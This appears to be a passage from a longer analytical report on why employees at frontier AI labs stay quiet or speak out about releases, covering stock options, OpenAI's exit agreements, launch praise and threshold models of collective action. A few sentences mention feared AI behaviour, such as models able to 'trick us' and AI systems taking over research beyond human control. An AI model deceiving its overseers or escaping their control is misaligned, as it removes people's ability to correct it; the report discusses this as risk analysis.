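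Ten of the 40 interviewees thought speaking up would make no difference. Later work supports the idea that this belief keeps people quiet. NYU Stern describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. The researchers concluded that people often withhold concerns because they feel they have little power compared with others at work.

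Employees at AI companies can find support for the belief that objecting won't stop a launch. Google launched Bard despite an employee's widely read plea not to. But launches can be stopped, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff may also hear more about objections that failed than about ones that worked. If a tester persuades her manager to fix a fault two months before launch, hardly anyone else will know she objected.

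Loyalty can keep employees quiet, just as fear can. Hirschman expected attachment to an organisation to keep critics inside long enough to object, but attachment to colleagues may keep them from objecting. Eleven of the interviewees feared damaging a relationship, and eight worried about the effect on someone else. One man did not want to embarrass his predecessor, who was about to retire. A lab employee who objects just before a launch is telling her teammates that months of their work must wait. She may also be implying that the colleagues who checked the model did a poor job, and some of them may be her friends.

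### Weak doubts and other people's decisions

Some employees stay quiet because they think it is the right thing to do. Thirteen interviewees said they had held back because of their own position, such as being new or inexperienced. An engineer who has seen a model do something odd once may assume, perhaps correctly, that the Safety Advisory Group has seen far more evidence and is better placed to judge.

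Several weak doubts can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault, and that a certain kind of odd result is twice as likely in a faulty model as in a sound one. One such result raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 18%, which few people would consider enough to stop a launch. Five independent results raise it to about 78%. If five employees each see one and decide it isn't worth mentioning, the company loses evidence that should have changed its decision.

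If five people all saw the same strange answer, they have one piece of evidence between them, but a manager who hears from each of them separately may think the case is stronger than it is. It would help to routinely ask testers for small doubts and record what each person saw. Testers could then mention a doubt without having to claim that it should stop the launch.

### Secrecy

Employees of frontier labs normally promise to keep company information confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a careless disclosure could reveal a security weakness or help someone misuse a model. A confidentiality agreement does not usually stop an employee from raising a doubt with her manager. It matters most when she has tried that and wants to go to someone outside the company.

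An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a release can either give a general warning, which they may dismiss for lack of evidence, or reveal the evidence and perhaps break her contract. The law limits what such contracts can forbid, but an employee without a lawyer may not know where the limits are. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Outsiders can consider that argument, but they can't check it as they could a test result.

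Secrecy can also make it harder to object inside a company. If only a few people are allowed to see a model's results, an employee worried about them can't easily ask a friend on another team whether the worry makes sense.

### Money

The best-known research on whether a financial stake in a company keeps employees quiet comes from accounting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options granted to ordinary employees. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set now. If the set price is $10 and the share price rises to $15, using the option gains the employee $5. If the company has been inflating its profits and the share price falls to $8 when the truth comes out, using the option gains the employee nothing. An employee who knows about the false accounts therefore has a financial reason to say nothing.

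The researchers collected 784 cases in which shareholders sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The cases involved 663 companies. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) reported that they covered 1,243 "violation years", one for each year of alleged misreporting at each company. The researchers compared these companies with others in a large database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation.

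Companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more stock options during the alleged misreporting than companies that faced no accusation, according to *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017). Their grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped. Among the accused companies, those with no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those that an insider had reported. The 78% figure compares the size of the grants, not the number of people who spoke up, so it doesn't measure the effect of options on whistleblowing.

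These are correlations. A fast-growing company might grant many options and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits, without using the options to buy silence. Every company in the misreporting group had been sued, so the study leaves out companies that misreported but were never sued. Only about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower, so the 78% is based on roughly 66 companies. In a published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a Berkeley scholar describes the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and calls for further research to rule out other explanations.

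The finding applies only partly to frontier labs. An employee who sees false accounts knows the company is breaking the rules, and she can expect the share price to fall if she reports it. An employee who doubts a model usually has no broken rule to report and can't be sure that the model will harm anyone, so she can accept the company's case for release without feeling that she is hiding anything. Money might have more influence here, because it is easier to let a financial interest sway an uncertain judgement than to ignore a known fraud, but this is a guess that the study didn't test.

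An Anthropic employee thinking of criticising a model in public could reasonably worry about the effect on her own shares and her colleagues'. The company has listed on Nasdaq, and its shares fell below their initial price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report, according to a Yahoo Finance story that IBTimes UK cites. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the fall.

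### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's contracts explicitly tied money to silence. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, it contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company, and they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

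OpenAI's terms put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. An employee with 2,400 vested shares worth $50 each would have risked $120,000 by refusing. Companies often offer departing staff extra money for such a promise instead, so those who refuse keep everything they have already earned. Vox reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days to sign and pushed back when they asked for more time.

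Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He had joined in 2022 to work on governance, and he left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He objected to its general conduct, not to one release. Time reported that he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He said at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later but did not yet know what he would say. He later signed an open letter with other current and former AI lab employees.

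Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published leaked documents that, Gizmodo reported, were signed by Altman and other senior executives and suggested that he did know. Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents. He may not have read or remembered that provision, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs.

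On 22 May, Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the contract. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said in a statement that NBC Los Angeles carried. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, therefore presumably kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

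OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, Quartz reported. It also said it would release former employees from the clause unless it was mutual, meaning that the company had promised not to criticise the employee either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the change freed "a majority" of past employees, which implies that some remained bound.

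The clause could have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, because people who obeyed it gave the company no reason to carry out the threat. No one can say how many criticisms it prevented, partly because the agreement forbade people to mention the clause.

Outsiders still know about these terms mainly from the statements of May 2024. OpenAI promised to change its standard paperwork, but that doesn't rule out a similar clause in a settlement negotiated with an individual. Former employees must also still keep confidential information secret. Kokotajlo signed nothing when he left, but he said he was still bound by what he had signed when he joined.

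### "Someone else will release it anyway"

An employee may think a launch is dangerous but expect a less careful competitor to release a similar model soon. Her company would then lose customers by delaying, with little benefit to public safety. The clause on competitors in OpenAI's framework gives this argument some official support.

It is hard to tell how many employees keep quiet because of the race to build human-level AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build it first. But he said this as a critic who had left, so it isn't evidence that the race persuaded people to stay silent.

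The argument is sometimes right. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a short delay may achieve very little. But if the competitor is three months behind, a delay gives the lab up to three months to repair the model or prepare for its misuse. The competitor may also change its plans. If employees at two labs keep quiet because they expect the other lab to go ahead, their silence makes both launches more likely. The argument would also be much weaker if the labs agreed on common limits. Mills noted that Altman has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

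### When everyone is waiting

Silence can also lead to more silence. For example, most students in a lecture may be lost, but if nobody raises a hand when the lecturer asks for questions, each student concludes that the others have understood. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject or doubt something but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it.

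In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a related behaviour, preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. Someone who dislikes a decision may applaud it rather than just stay silent. Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions, including those in eastern Europe in 1989, can surprise almost everyone. People decide whether to speak partly based on how many others already have, so a small change can have a very large effect.

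Employees who doubt a release may keep quiet because too few colleagues have objected before them. In a hypothetical group of six doubters, the first will object whatever the others do, the second will object once one person has, the third once two people have, and so on up to the sixth, who needs five. The first person speaks, the second follows, and soon all six have objected. If the second person were slightly more nervous and needed two others to speak first, only the first would object. The manager would then hear from one objector instead of six, even though all six had the same doubts as before.

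No published study seems to have measured either effect at a frontier lab. Interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that pluralistic ignorance isn't always needed to explain silence. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and also felt unable to raise it, so they didn't think they were alone. The researchers didn't check this with the colleagues, and some of the interviewees may have been wrong. If they were right, the managers were the ones who didn't know, and Morrison and Milliken warn that managers may take silence for agreement.

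Employees at frontier labs may be less likely than those at other companies to keep quiet about their doubts, because they argue about AI risk all the time. At Google, anyone who read the internal discussion of Bard could see that other people had doubts. But members of a small team working on a secret model have fewer ways to find out whether others share their doubts. Morrison and Milliken also expected shared beliefs about the danger of speaking up to form more easily among similar people who work closely together, which describes many research teams.

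This makes a sudden increase in dissent hard to interpret. After the Axios report, the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent and capable in internal tests. Those people may have changed their minds, or they may have had the same doubts for years and started to admit them once others did. Telling these explanations apart would take an anonymous survey, repeated over time, that asked employees both what they thought of a release and what they believed their colleagues thought.

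## What does public praise from employees tell an outsider?

Outsiders can read what a frontier lab's employees write when a model comes out, even though they can't survey them. Much of it is supportive. Employees demonstrate the product, post about it on launch day and defend it against critics. Some admit they are worried but support the release anyway.

OpenAI's launch of Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 produced examples of all of these within days. The model makes short videos with sound, and OpenAI released it with a social app, Sora, that let people put themselves and their friends into the videos. The app was more contested than the model. Critics feared deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) and an addictive feed of "slop", or worthless AI-generated content.

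### Praise and worry over Sora 2

Members of the Sora team presented the app to reporters before the launch as a way to encourage creativity over passive viewing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Staff also appeared in the launch video. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Sora 2*, that the team had tried putting themselves into videos months earlier and "all had a blast with it". Altman wrote in a blog post, also titled *Sora 2*, that the launch felt "to many of us" like a ChatGPT moment for creativity.

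Two OpenAI researchers were less comfortable. John Hallman works on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote that he "felt some concern" when he first learned OpenAI was releasing Sora 2, but that the team had done "the absolute best job" it could to design a positive experience. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, felt a "mix of worry and excitement". He called Sora 2 "technically amazing" but thought it "premature to congratulate ourselves on avoiding the pitfalls of other social media apps" and of deepfakes. The Verge's article *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* quotes both posts.

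In the quoted passages, neither man asked OpenAI to delay or withdraw the app. Hallman described a past concern and didn't say whether it had gone away, while Barak was still worried when he wrote.

OpenAI is not reported to have answered Hallman or Barak directly, but it had already admitted to similar worries. Altman wrote in his launch post that "we also feel some trepidation", because the service could become addictive and people could use it for bullying. In its announcement, the company called doomscrolling, addiction and isolation "top of mind" and promised to poll users on their wellbeing, Fortune (2025) reported. Hallman and Barak took less of a risk than it might seem, because their chief executive had said much the same. Barak went a little further. OpenAI was presenting Sora as designed to avoid the usual harms of social media, and he wrote that it was too early to claim success.

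Altman did reply to critics outside the company. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) recalled that he had written in September that without more computing power, OpenAI might have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. A widely shared post then mocked him for launching "AI slop videos" instead. According to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, Altman answered that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He added that it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". Three former employees told NPR they weren't surprised by the launch, which came as investors were pressing OpenAI to repeat the success of ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2025).

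Barak's caution soon looked justified. OpenAI had given the app moderation, watermarks and controls over the use of a person's likeness, but within two weeks NPR found that users were getting around some of these. In November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. OpenAI blocks nudity, but J.B. Branch, who wrote the group's letter, said people were using the app to harass women with fetish videos that got past its restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. None of this contradicts Hallman, because a team can do its best and still fail to stop determined users.

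### Why employees praise a launch

Employees may praise a product simply because they like it. The Sora team had used the app for months, and many other people seemed to enjoy it too. Platformer cites an estimate of 164,000 downloads in the first two days, even though new users needed an invitation.

Employees may also be proud of their colleagues. Hallman praised how hard and how well the team had worked. An outsider can believe that praise and still think OpenAI should never have built a social network.

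It is harder to tell whether money influenced the praise. In the week of the launch, OpenAI completed a sale of $6.6 billion of employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. Praise was unlikely to raise the price of a sale already agreed, but employees who still held shares stood to gain from a higher price in the next one. The sale may also have made it easier for employees to leave. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a long and mostly hostile review of the app, quotes one commentator who expected a wave of resignations among people who had joined to cure cancer and had just become rich. Nothing published shows that Hallman or Barak sold shares, or that money affected what they wrote.

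Praise is part of the job for some staff. A team member who presents the app to reporters can't easily tell them it's a bad idea, so outsiders learn little from her enthusiasm. Hallman worked on something else, and few people would have noticed if he had posted nothing, so his support for the launch is slightly better evidence of what he thought. No report suggests that OpenAI told employees to post.

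An employee may also want to keep her influence. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer quoted in Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things*, wrote that the company "pays a lot of attention to Twitter" and that someone there would probably read and consider a viral post about it. If he is right, a public post can be a form of voice, and managers may listen more readily to a worry that comes with a compliment. This could explain a mixed post like Barak's, but he could equally have been describing how he felt.

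An employee with valuable shares and a friend on the team may still believe her own praise, so finding these motives doesn't show that she has hidden doubts. A later change of mood is also weak evidence of what people thought before. Fortune (2024) recounted that hundreds of OpenAI staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the company rehired Altman, and that several prominent insiders had left in protest six months later. Those who left may have changed their minds in between, or may never have joined the threat.

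### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much praise should change an outsider's mind. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees and 30% of them doubt a release. In public, 20% of the doubters praise it, and so do 60% of the rest. That makes 60 doubters and 420 others who praise it. The chance that a person who praises the release has doubts is

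0.06 / (0.06 + 0.42) = 12.5%.

In this example, when an employee praises the release, the chance that they have doubts about it falls from 30% to 12.5%, but only because people without doubts are three times as likely to praise it. If both groups praised it at the same rate, the chance would stay at 30% and an outsider would learn nothing from the praise. If managers make it awkward not to join in, and half the doubters now praise the release, the outsider sees more praise, but the chance that an employee who praises it has doubts is about 26%.

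Silence is also weak evidence of doubts. In the original example, 240 employees with doubts and 280 without them don't praise the release, so an employee who says nothing has a 46% chance of having doubts. That is higher than the average for all employees, but she is still more likely to have none.

The total could also mislead an outsider. She would see 480 people praising the release and perhaps nobody criticising it, which looks like near-unanimous support even though 300 employees have doubts. To estimate how many have doubts, she would need to know how many people stayed silent and how readily each group speaks, and outsiders know neither.

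Even sincere praise from an employee can be poor evidence that the company should release the model. A designer, for example, may have no doubts simply because she has never seen the results of the dangerous-capability tests.

### Criticising a competitor

Barak had been more critical of another company's product that summer. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 without a system card. Barak pointed out that labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish one. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would worsen people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported his posts along with one by Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing". According to Fortune (2025), Marks called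 this "reckless" and said it broke with the industry's best practices.

xAI did respond to complaints about Grok 4's behaviour that month. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up the views of Musk or xAI. The company said it had changed the model's instructions and published the details, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The quoted statement doesn't address the missing system card, though xAI published one in August.

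It is much easier to criticise a competitor than your own employer. Marks did not have to face the people whose work he called reckless, and xAI could not dismiss him or pass him over for promotion. He wasn't discussing anything Anthropic had told him in confidence. His own company might even benefit if customers came to think of xAI as careless. He still took some risk, since he might one day want to work with the people he criticised.

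Researchers risk little by criticizing a competitor, and this biases what outsiders hear. A researcher whose employer publishes system cards is quick to notice when a competitor doesn't, but has less reason to bring up a weakness that both companies share. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its summer 2025 index that no major AI company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. According to Fortune's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic were more transparent but also lacked robust safety strategies. Someone who read only the posts about Grok 4 could conclude that xAI was the only company with a problem.

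Readers also have to notice the conflict of interest themselves. The Platformer column on Sora begins with a disclosure that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic, but a short post on X may include no such disclosure.

The criticism can still be correct despite the bias. Anyone could check in July that Grok 4 had no system card, and researchers at other labs are among the few people who know what testing is normal. It makes sense to check their factual claims and give less weight to how strongly they word them.

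It also helps to check whether critics hold their own employer to the same standard. Barak at least partly did, since he publicly expressed doubts about OpenAI's Sora. He was milder about Sora than about Grok 4, but that doesn't prove a double standard. OpenAI had described its safeguards for Sora at launch, while he was criticising xAI for publishing nothing about its tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and other launches in 2026

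When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the praise that reached the press came mainly from executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, called it a "generational leap" at a press briefing and said people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Horne (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company did not officially call the model AGI.

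Brockman may well have meant it, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so nobody can show that he was wrong. He was also talking about what Astra could do. Many people doubt a release because they think the model is very powerful, so an employee who wanted OpenAI to cancel Astra could have agreed with everything he said.

OpenAI separately claimed that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The Ukrainian site 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman also urged caution, because AI systems are becoming extremely powerful and their consequences are hard to understand. A warning like this may frighten some customers, but it also advertises how powerful the product is, so it isn't clearly against the company's interest.

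Press reports of the Astra launch don't seem to include mixed posts by researchers like the ones about Sora 2. Staff may have written some that no reporter covered, so their absence from the news doesn't show that employees agreed about Astra, or that OpenAI kept them quiet.

The views of Anthropic's staff are also hard to judge. In September, the company's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, posted a warning about the speed of AI development within weeks of the release of Claude Fable 5.1. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reproduces the post. It doesn't mention any launch, so it doesn't show whether he supported or opposed Fable 5.1. The people who told Mills about doubts over particular models spoke anonymously.

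### Which statements carry more information

An employee's statement is informative if someone who privately disagreed would be unlikely to make it. Specific statements often meet this standard. Aidan Clark, a vice-president at OpenAI who works on training, said the company had used earlier models to oversee Astra's training, according to 24tv.ua. An outsider learns more from this than from "generational leap", because Clark described a practice that an outside evaluator could ask to see and that some people would find alarming.

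Specific praise is riskier for doubters, who can call a model "amazing" without lying but would have to invent a good test result. Suppose that, in the example above, 5% of doubters and 30% of the rest would publicly describe a good result from a test they had run. About 7% of the people who did so would then be doubters, compared with 12.5% of those who gave general praise. Specificity matters for warnings too. When current and former lab employees published an open letter about AI risk in 2024, Platformer complained that they offered few details.

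Employees can support their public praise with precise figures that don't establish what they claim. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, members of the Sora team argued that their feed encouraged people to create videos instead of scrolling mindlessly. According to the episode, nearly all users made a video on their first day, and 70% did when they came back. Outsiders don't have the data to check this. The first users may also not have been typical, because they were keen enough to find an invitation, and someone who makes one video may then scroll for hours.

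Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight too, but a small admission can be an easy way to make praise more convincing. An admission counts for more if critics could use it. Barak's meets that test because he told the public that OpenAI could not yet claim to have avoided the harms it said it was designing against. Roon, a pseudonymous poster widely known to work at OpenAI, defended short videos against what he called a "moral panic", but he also wrote that a feed of only AI videos is "a worse product" than one that mixes them with videos made by people. This was awkward for an OpenAI employee to say in the week the company launched an AI-only feed, so it is probably what he thought.

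Altman made the most checkable statement about Sora. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel the app had improved their lives. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. Ryan Lowe, an AI researcher, thought this deserved praise if OpenAI followed through, and asked it to publish its data on user satisfaction. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* is more cynical and predicts that a company that got bad results would hide them and stop asking. Altman didn't say in his published principles who would see the results. A promise to publish them on a fixed date, whatever they showed, would have been much stronger evidence of confidence, because a team that expected bad results would have been reluctant to make it.

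## When do employees act together?

The six hypothetical doubters were waiting for one another to object. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens in a group of any size when people's decisions depend on each other in this way.

### Granovetter's thresholds

A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before she does. Once that many have acted, she thinks the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. One may only mildly support the cause, while the other may care deeply about it but fear losing her job.

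Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens" in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

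The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when the people who have already joined are too few to persuade anyone else. Granovetter applied the rule to 100 people whose thresholds form a bell curve around an average of 25. If the thresholds are fairly close together, with a standard deviation below about 12.2, at most about six people join. If they are spread slightly more widely, nearly everyone joins.

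Luck also affects whether people act together. Suppose each person joins a riot only once a certain share of the crowd is rioting, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% across a large population. If crowds of 100 form at random, about 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one person willing to start but nobody ready to follow. So about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none. Similarly, employees at one lab could write a famous letter while employees with the same views at another lab did nothing.

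### How to collect signatures

Granovetter thought his model could also apply to strikes, and expected teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds than those with tenure. At a frontier lab, a new employee whose shares have not vested may similarly wait for more colleagues to act first than a well-known researcher would.

Signing anonymously is less risky, so it lowers people's thresholds for joining. Suppose anonymity lowers everyone's threshold by one in the crowd that produced one rioter. The two people who were each waiting for two others now need only one. They join, the rest of the crowd follows, and the number of participants rises from 1 to 100, though nobody has changed their mind about the cause. But colleagues can't tell whether an anonymous signer of a letter is someone whose judgement they trust.

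People can respond only to signatures they know about. If the organisers keep the count secret, an employee who would sign after 50 others cannot tell that 300 already have. Organisers can solve this by publishing the count or sharing it privately with the people they approach.

It also matters who has signed. Granovetter considered someone who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has done so. If only 48 people have joined, she doesn't. But suppose she knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend's decision twice the weight of a stranger's. She then in effect sees 63 joiners out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. A respected scientist might have a similar influence on colleagues who have never met her. A senior manager's signature also suggests that the company won't punish people for signing.

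The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of private opinion, because it depends partly on who signed first, what they risked and who could see them sign. The threshold model doesn't explain where people's preferences come from, and in its simplest form it assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. No published study seems to have measured these thresholds at a frontier lab.

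### Three letters

Three letters from lab employees show how much these conditions can vary. None of them opposed a particular release.

| | November 2023 letter | A Right to Warn (June 2024) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | OpenAI's board resigns and Altman returns | Freedom to raise concerns about risk without punishment | US support for developing ways to slow AI progress |
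| Signers | 747 of 770 OpenAI employees | 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI | 1,134 on the first day and 1,386 later, from several companies |
| Rank | All levels, including top executives | No top executives | All levels, including a chief executive and several chief scientists |
| Anonymity | Signed by name | 6 of 13 anonymous | 267 of the first 1,134 anonymous |
| Personal cost | Low, with a job offer from Microsoft | High, especially for current employees | Low where management agreed |
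| Result | Altman returned within days | OpenAI pointed to its existing channels | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but the US government opposed a pause |

#### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dispute was about who should run the company. Investors could not vote the directors out, because the board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI.

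By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had hired Altman to help lead a new AI team. Nearly 500 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day.

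The signers warned that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported that, according to the letter, Microsoft had offered a job to every OpenAI employee. Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that the jobs would match employees' current pay. People who threaten to quit together usually risk unemployment if their colleagues back out, and Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk.

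Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Even employees with no strong opinion of Altman therefore had a financial reason to want him back quickly. This doesn't prove that anyone signed for the money, since employees could also have signed to save a company that seemed about to collapse.

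Some employees may have signed because their colleagues pressed them to. That December, Business Insider cited unnamed staff who said that colleagues had called people late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and that some had felt pressured. These accounts are weak evidence of why several hundred people signed. But once only 23 employees had not signed, they would have been easy to notice. As more people sign, signing becomes safer, and refusing can eventually become uncomfortable.

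Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had reportedly played a key part in removing Altman. On Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", in a post that DailyAI reproduced, and he also signed the letter. Any employee who had trusted the board because Sutskever was on it now had much less reason to do so.

Like the employees, investors were trying to get Altman back to OpenAI, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft could accept either outcome, since it would employ Altman if the board refused to reinstate him and keep its stake in a working company if the board agreed.

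The directors refused at first, but within days Altman was chief executive again, as Hetzner (2023) reported. The employees did not get everything they asked for, because one director, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The letter's effect cannot be separated from that of Microsoft and the other investors. The board might reasonably have doubted that hundreds of employees would leave if Microsoft had not offered them jobs. If the employees had not threatened to leave, Microsoft would have gained only a few famous executives, and OpenAI would still have had a workforce. The offer and the threat together made it likely that the board would soon have no company to oversee if it held firm.

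The 747 signatures show that almost everyone was willing to join the threat, but they aren't a count of the people who thought the board was wrong about Altman. An employee who agreed with the board could still have signed to save her job, her shares or the company.

#### A Right to Warn, June 2024

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had connections with Google DeepMind. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

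The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risk or take away vested benefits because of it. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. It would let current and former employees discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that employees should use the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

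All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who gave his name while working at a frontier lab. Six of the eight former employees, who could no longer lose their jobs by signing, gave their names, as Granovetter's reasoning about tenure would predict. Three prominent scientists from outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their endorsements made it more credible but could not protect current employees from their managers.

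More people may have agreed with the letter than the 13 who signed it. The anonymous signers took a risk for a letter that might have achieved nothing, so each of their signatures is quite strong evidence of real concern. The number may be small because most sympathisers were too frightened to sign, or because few people supported the fourth principle, which might have let a company's secrets out, and the list of names isn't enough to tell which.

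OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The Decoder noted that the company had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. The signers also wanted channels to regulators and to an independent organisation, and OpenAI did not commit to their principles in its reply.

#### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

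Two years later, a much larger group signed a far more cautious letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI systems could soon take over AI research and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace. The letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

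Nolan (2026) made clear in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers were not asking any company to slow down immediately. Some news reports blurred this point. Gold (2026), for example, wrote in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

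The letter's careful wording probably helped to attract signatures. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the organisers for choosing "pace" over "pause" and for not spelling out every danger. Someone could sign without believing that it was already time to slow down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, was glad the letter existed but criticised it for "softpedaling" a threat to all of humanity. Both may be right, because a weaker statement is easier to sign but outsiders learn less from each signature.

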